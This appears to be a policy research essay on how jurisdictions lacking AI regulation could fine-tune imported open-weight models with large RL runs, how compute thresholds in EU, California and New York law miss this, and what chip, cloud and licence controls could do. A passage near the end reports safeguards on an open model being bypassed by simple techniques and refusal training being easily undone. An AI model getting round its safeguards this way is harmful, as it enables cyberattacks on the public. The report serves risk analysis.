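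New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same scope as SB 53 after its amendments, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Its 10²⁶ threshold also counts compute used for later modifications, and it borrows California's definition of a developer, so it has the same ambiguity. Unlike California, New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. It also gives regulators direct power to make rules, which might let New York resolve the ambiguity sooner.

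### The separate threshold in SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with modifications more directly by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The June 2024 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

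The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". RL probably fits this definition because its rollouts are new data, although the wording suggests that the drafters were thinking of examples written in advance. Anyone who did enough fine-tuning became a developer with the full set of duties, so the compute that counted was clearly the fine-tuner's.

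The bill's weakness was that the base already had to be a covered model. The haven in the example adds slightly more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its base took only 6 × 10²⁴, so the bill would not have applied.

The table compares the example with two larger bases. In each case the newcomer and the developer of the base are separate companies.

| | Example | Larger base | Very large base |
|---|---|---|---|
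| Base model (FLOP) | 6 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Added by the newcomer | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| EU: does the newcomer pass the one-third limit? | yes | no | no |
| California and New York: is it a frontier model? | no | yes | yes |
| California and New York: is the newcomer a frontier developer? | no | probably not | probably not |
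| SB 1047, June 2024 version: is the model covered because of the fine-tuning? | no | no | yes, if the base cost over $100 million |

The newcomer with the smallest total is the only one that exceeds the EU's limit, because the other two started from models trained with much more compute. The EU's rule measures how much a newcomer changed a model, which is a reasonable way to decide who should write the documentation but a poor guide to how capable the newcomer's model is.

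### Does a coding model count as general-purpose?

A haven could most easily reach the frontier in coding alone, so it matters whether these laws cover specialist models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. It counts code as text. A model is exempt if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and the Commission's examples include transcribing speech, playing chess and forecasting the weather.

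A model like Composer has little in common with those examples, because it has to understand instructions in ordinary language, plan, search through files and explain what it did. It also started from a general-purpose model and may have kept much of that model's ability, despite what Cursor says about taxes and poems. The Act's test is what a model can competently do, so advertising it only for programming would not be enough. A developer that wanted the exemption would need test results showing that its model had become poor at most other things.

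California's wording leaves more room for argument. A foundation model there must be trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks and "designed for generality of output". A coding model built on Kimi easily meets the first two conditions, but its developer could argue that the model was designed for code. Composer 2.5 used too little training compute for this argument to matter, but the argument could matter for a coding model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

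### Federal bills and a draft treaty

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further than the state laws, though none had passed by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

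These powers would work better for heavy post-training than a rule about the pretraining run does. An evaluator inside a company can see a large RL run, and an approval at release applies to the finished model, however its developer divided the training between pretraining and RL. Whether the powers would cover a newcomer that starts from an imported base model depends on the definitions. California's definition of a developer is ambiguous on this point, so a bill that copied it would be too.

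The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Without the separate post-training limit, a developer could keep improving existing models that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The haven in the example would use 330 times the post-training limit.

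Even this limit would allow RL runs as large as those for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Pro. But a much lower limit would be very hard to enforce, because about 130 H100s running at 10% of peak speed could perform 10²³ FLOP in 90 days.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply. The rule exempted open-weight models, so it would not have stopped a haven from downloading Kimi, but it would have made it harder for an American company to license a closed model to a haven and send the weights there.

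### Three possible repairs

The simplest fix is to count all the compute behind a model, whoever used it. The EU's annex already does this, and California could do it by adding one sentence to its definition of a developer. The main objection is that this would cover far too many people, because anyone who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would become a frontier developer. Heim and Koessler raised this problem with re-measuring models in 2024.

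A minimum for the newcomer's own contribution would avoid this, but it has to be fixed rather than relative. The EU's is relative, so the amount a newcomer can add without passing it grows with the base. On a base of 10²⁷ FLOP, a newcomer could add 3.3 × 10²⁶, ten times as much as the haven in the example adds. SB 1047's minimum of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is fixed, but it would work better if it applied whenever the combined total was high enough, whether or not the base was already a covered model. No compute count would catch a small, efficient RL run or a model that owes its ability to distillation.

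Capability tests could catch both. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a test for modified models that combines a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates new risks or worsens existing ones. The duties would grow with the extent of the change and the likely harm. Hacker and Holweg also want the original provider to test the base model under standard conditions and the modifier to test its version in the setting where people will use it, so that a regulator can trace a fault to one or the other.

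A developer can plan its compute before training a model, but it can't know how the model will score on capability tests. Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark and the harness, as they did for Composer 2, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would choose the conditions that made its model look weakest. Capability tests would therefore need an independent tester, and they work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

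Regulators could also regulate the companies that build models instead of classifying the models. A law could apply to any company that spent more than a certain amount on AI development, and cover everything the company did, including experiments, RL and models it used only internally. Such a law would not depend on where pretraining ended. SB 53 does a little of this by reserving its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

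This would work well for OpenAI or Google but badly for a newcomer, because a company in a haven could build its first model before it had any revenue. A spending threshold would be better, but it would have to be fairly low. The full cost of a project like Composer 2.5 was roughly $300 million to $900 million in the earlier estimates, so a $1 billion threshold would miss it.

### When the laws reach a developer abroad

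The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission interprets this to include offering the model through an API, building it into a mobile app or chatbot, and uploading the weights to a site from which people in the EU can download them. A provider outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there first.

Even if a company in a haven only uses the model internally, the guidelines may treat it as being on the market when that use is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

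Importing a base model can also change which company is responsible for it. Suppose a developer supplies a model outside the EU, and a second company builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The Commission normally treats the original developer as the model's provider. But if that developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the company selling the product is treated as the provider instead. The developer of an open-weight model could therefore pass on the responsibility by adding a sentence to its licence. It might then lose the Act's benefits for open-source models, since those require a licence that lets anyone use the model freely.

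New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's law has no explicit limit of this kind, and Gluck notes that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for places outside the state. But a state would struggle to enforce its law against a company with no staff, customers or assets there.

All these laws give a foreign developer an incentive to comply only if it wants access to the markets they cover. The AI Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so even a very large RL run in a haven doesn't trigger its duties if the developer never intends to offer the model in the EU. A government that trained a model on an imported base and used it only within its own borders could stay outside the scope of all these laws.

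## Could a haven keep up, and could other states stop it?

A haven outside all these laws still has to pay for the training that follows pretraining, which for some models is now the larger part of the cost. The growth of RL makes the legal distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning less meaningful, but it also removes most of what a haven saves by importing a base model.

### What an imported base saves

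Suppose a frontier model takes T FLOP of training in total, and RL accounts for a share s of it. A haven that downloads a comparable base model for free skips the pretraining and pays only for the RL:

haven's bill = s × T

saving = (1 − s) × T

The table sets the cost of pretraining at 100 units and lets RL grow.

| | RL share (s) | Pretraining | RL (the haven's bill) | Part of the total saved |
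|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's ratio | about 4% | 100 | 3.75 | 96% |
| Equal stages | 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Composer 2.5's ratio | 85% | 100 | 567 | 15% |

Ord places Grok 4 at about the middle row, based on a chart of the two stages' compute in xAI's launch video. The last row includes all of Cursor's own training as RL, though some of it was continued pretraining.

From the first row to the last, the compute the haven must supply rises about 150-fold, while the compute it saves by importing the base model stays at 100 units. A law that counted only pretraining would miss 4% of the compute in the first row and 85% in the last, so exploiting this gap took the least compute when the gap looked least important.

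The calculation leaves out experiments. It assumes that the imported base is as good as the frontier developer's own, that the haven gets as much out of each FLOP, and that pretraining stays the same size. If a developer raises s by cutting pretraining, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did with GPT-5, the haven does not necessarily need more compute.

### Weaker bases, finished models and single fields

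If a weaker base needs k times as much RL to reach the same level, importing it is cheaper than doing all the training only while k × s is below 1. At R1-Zero's ratio, the haven could run 28 times as much RL as the frontier developer and still save money. When pretraining and RL cost the same, it could run up to twice as much. When RL's share is 85%, it could run only about 18% more, so a slightly worse base can eliminate the saving. Some bases may never reach the frontier, however much RL the haven runs.

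Importing a finished model can reduce what the haven has to supply, because the model already includes some RL. If it contains a fraction f of the RL that the frontier model received, and the haven can build on it, the haven has to supply only (1 − f) × s × T. If RL makes up 85% of the total and four-fifths of it is already done, the haven supplies 17% of the total. The growth of RL therefore removes most of the saving from importing a base model, but much less of the saving from importing a finished one. The best models available to download in late 2026 are finished models, though the haven might have to repeat some of their post-training.

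A haven that wants capability in only one field can also skip the RL for the others. If security tasks took up a tenth of a frontier developer's RL compute, and RL was 85% of its total training compute, copying that part would take 8.5% of the total. This is a best case, because skills in one field may depend on training in another.

### How far behind are the downloads?

Researchers can't easily tell how much of the frontier's training a downloaded model contains, so they usually measure how long ago a closed model was equally good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

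When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. The other 29 days have passed since then, and the lag will keep growing by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. If a haven had started a 90-day training run on November 4, its starting point would be about five months behind by the end of the run.

The lag also doesn't show how far ahead the current leader is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) noted that China's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model was nine index points ahead. On Raschka's chart, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 and K3.1 Pro 337. An open model could take more or less than three months to make up those 31 points.

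Epoch AI's broader index gives a similar lag of four months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). They compare the average gap in scores to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average lag of about three months for October 2025, so there is little sign that open models are catching up across fields.

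The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated in October that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. About two months of the lag had built up since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

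The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on simulated attacks against whole networks, though it considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

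Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI also gave six models tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

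### What further training can add

These figures all describe models as their developers released them. A haven would train such a model further, so the lag measures only where the haven would start. Two releases in 2026 better indicate what it could reach, because in each the developer kept the same base model and changed only the post-training.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to SemiAnalysis, about two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain to post-training.

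| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software development) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks solved out of 869, two-hour limit) | 29 | 105 | 216 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 1,508 | 1,769 | 1,743 |

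Post-training closed about four-fifths of the gap on the first three benchmarks and about two-fifths on ExploitGym. On GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis ran, GLM-5.3 ranked above every other model listed. The improvement therefore wasn't confined to coding, although Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the model as probably narrower than the leading closed ones. GLM-5.3 also can't process images.

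The other release, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, had extra RL on hundreds of kinds of task, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). On Raschka's chart, K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. With more post-training, the same base model closed the gap by about a month, even as the frontier advanced.

A haven might not do as well with the same download. Z.ai and Moonshot knew how they had trained their models, could return to earlier versions, and already had large stocks of tasks. Z.ai's model card also doesn't list how much compute the gains took. The lag could therefore overstate how far behind a well-equipped haven would end up, or understate it for a haven with the chips but not the skills. To measure this directly, an outside team would need to train the same download further with a known amount of compute and compare the result with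 the closed models of that date. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 comes closest, but it covers only coding.

### Why a haven might succeed

A haven can keep using any weights it has already copied, and a good base can stay useful for a long time. If Kourabi and Patel are right, OpenAI was still building the GPT-5 series on the base of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. A haven with K3.1 Pro could keep improving it for a year or more, even if nobody published another model.

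Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability. If that requirement fell threefold each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is close to the higher estimate for Composer 2.5. The threefold rate is only an illustration, but at any steady rate of decline a haven can eventually reach today's frontier, even if the frontier has moved far ahead by then.

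This matters most for dangerous abilities, since a model that can do serious harm can still do it after a better one appears. A model may need to be strong in only one field to do such harm, and cybersecurity is the clearest example. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete working attacks by itself. Their employer, Anthropic, had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, but a separate team found something similar. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, report that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before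 users received them, for roughly $1,000 each.

Z.ai says that the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. A haven that trained a model mainly to write software might therefore unintentionally make it good at hacking too. A developer can try to limit this, as Moonshot did by removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro. But AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It is less clear how much effort it takes to restore a removed ability.

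Defenders can use the same models, and AISI treats the delay before an open model catches up as time for them to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that it is already too late to keep such abilities in responsible hands. If so, a haven would add less to the danger in cybersecurity than open releases already have. A haven would add more danger in a field where downloadable models are still weak but further training could make them strong.

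### Why it might only follow

A haven that relies on imported base models can't decide when the next one arrives or how good it is. Its own RL can make up for this for a while, but eventually frontier models will be built on larger or better-pretrained bases. The haven then has to wait for someone to publish a comparable base model or pay for its own pretraining.

Frontier compute also keeps rising, and Epoch AI reported fourfold annual growth for the largest training runs. At that rate, a haven would need 16 times as much compute after two years to match them, if the RL share stayed the same. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because the leaders can use them too. Ord estimates that RL compute grew about a millionfold up to late 2025 while total training costs no more than doubled. A follower could once copy those gains cheaply, but another increase of that size would cost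 anyone more.

The public comparisons also leave out the best models. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so his comparison would exclude Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to Interconnects, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally than Z.ai or Moonshot. It attributes much of the Chinese companies' apparent success to timing, since the American companies tend to take months to release a finished model and Z.ai probably takes days. If a laboratory holds back its best model for three months, a downloadable model that is three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the laboratory's best.

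Open models also don't keep up equally well in every field. Epoch AI lists a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. A haven could choose which fields to pursue, but a government that wanted frontier-level capability in every field would need far more tasks, graders and data.

Judging by Z.ai and Moonshot, a well-funded haven could probably stay within several months of the public frontier in coding and similar fields, as long as others keep publishing strong models. There is much less reason to think it could catch up with the models that laboratories keep private, and an imported base model gives it no obvious way to overtake them.

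### Stopping the supply of weights

Other states could try to stop developers from publishing new weights. This would not affect existing copies, so it would work slowly, as those models fell behind newer ones.

It would also need cooperation between rivals. If only Chinese developers stopped, a haven could switch to Amazon's Ergo and start about three months further behind, at current scores. If everyone stopped, the best available download would fall another year behind every year. The haven could offset some of that with RL, but it would eventually have to pretrain its own model. The full effect would take perhaps a year or two to show, judging by how long OpenAI seems to have used one base.

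China could have the largest immediate effect. In July 2026, its officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's top AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering controls on training data and chip designs as well as weights. But that same month President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source, while also calling for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. The October export proposal gives the government a way to restrict the supply of models, but The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't cutting it off now.

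A ban on publication would also take away major benefits. AISI notes that users can run open models privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research requires the weights. A narrower policy would delay only models that fail tests for dangerous abilities, but it would work only if the tests could find those abilities before release.

American companies are also trying to stop other developers from training models on their models' answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new measures at Anthropic, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Such measures could take effect as soon as a company changes its service, but they can't remove answers that others have already collected.

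Interconnects doubts that copied answers are the main reason Chinese models keep up. It gives more weight to skill and to RL environments, which American data companies are reportedly selling to Chinese laboratories. A haven could presumably buy them too. Export rules might slow the haven down, although a capable team can build its own environments.

### Restricting chips and cloud access

Chip controls limit how much RL a haven can run, and they have become more powerful as RL has grown. Suppose a frontier model needs 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, on chips that reach 40% of their peak speed. If RL were 4% of that total, a haven could run the RL in 90 days with about 5,000 H100s. If RL were 85%, it would need about 110,000. A country could fairly easily acquire 5,000 H100s without special permission, but 110,000 would be a major purchase from suppliers that the United States can regulate.

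A ban on new sales takes effect quickly but leaves installed chips running for years. Even after a ban, the chips that the United States has already approved for G42 in the UAE could finish the larger run in under four months. But if frontier runs kept growing fourfold a year, a cluster large enough for one today would have a quarter of the chips it needed after a year and a sixteenth after two, ignoring efficiency gains. A haven could also turn to Chinese chips, though limited supply and the difficulty of running RL on them might hold it back.

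Cloud access is the quickest to cut off, because the provider controls the machines and can end a customer's access during a run. This would hurt a small haven most, since it would probably rent most of its chips, but would have little effect on a state that owns its data centres. Because an RL run can use clusters in several countries, a restriction in only one of them might move part of the work to the others. To prevent this, providers in the main chip-owning countries would have to apply similar rules to the same customers.

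Restrictions that cover a training run the size of Composer 2.5's would also burden many ordinary companies and universities, while restrictions aimed only at the largest runs would let a haven specialise in one field.

### Licences and market access

Licence terms mainly affect companies that need to do business openly. Moonshot's revenue limit for K3 could make a start-up in a haven negotiate with Moonshot before selling access to its model, and a future licence could forbid further training in certain places. A developer can add such terms as soon as its next release, but it can't normally withdraw permission it has already given. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying GLM-5.2's licence has "no regional limits". A haven's government could also refuse to enforce a foreign licence, so licence terms are probably the weakest of the available measures.

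Denying market access reduces the income from a model but doesn't stop anyone from training it. A government that already has the legal power to exclude a model, as the EU now does, can act within days, but passing a new law takes much longer. The United States has so far responded to Chinese open models with procurement bans and technical defences, and Zhou reports no blanket ban as of October 2026. A start-up that needs to recover several hundred million dollars could fail if it lost both the EU and US markets, but a government that wants a model for its own use could pay for it without that income.

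Market access also matters for training, because customers provide feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories might pull ahead of open models in one area by running RL directly on user feedback. A haven without foreign customers would have less of this feedback and less money. The effect would build up gradually and be small in fields such as mathematics, where software can grade the model's attempts.

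### Can outsiders recognise an RL run?

Controls on large RL runs would be easier to enforce if other states could see the runs. They can often estimate a data centre's size and electricity use from outside, but they can't tell from those estimates what the chips are computing.

RL is harder to recognise than pretraining because much of it consists of generating text, as a chatbot service does. On the higher estimate, Cursor's RL for Composer 2.5 generated nearly 120 trillion tokens. A chatbot service would generate that many in 90 days if 13 million people each received 100,000 tokens a day.

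The weight updates are more distinctive, because they need a large linked cluster and ordinary serving doesn't change the model. An inspector with access to the computers and their records should therefore be able to tell a complete RL run from serving. This could be harder if the inspector saw only the site that generated the attempts.

A cloud provider knows who rents its large clusters and for how long. It may be able to tell that a customer is training a model rather than serving one, but it may not know which model or why. Reporting rules could require customers to disclose this, but the rules would work much less well where a government owns the data centre and refuses inspections.

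Larger training runs are also easier to detect. A run like Composer 2.5's might need only 15 megawatts and would be very hard to pick out from other computing. A frontier-scale run would need at least 180 megawatts, and the chip purchases and construction would attract attention even if nobody could see the training. Other states would probably notice a haven trying to match the frontier across many fields, but they could easily miss one training a model for a single dangerous field.
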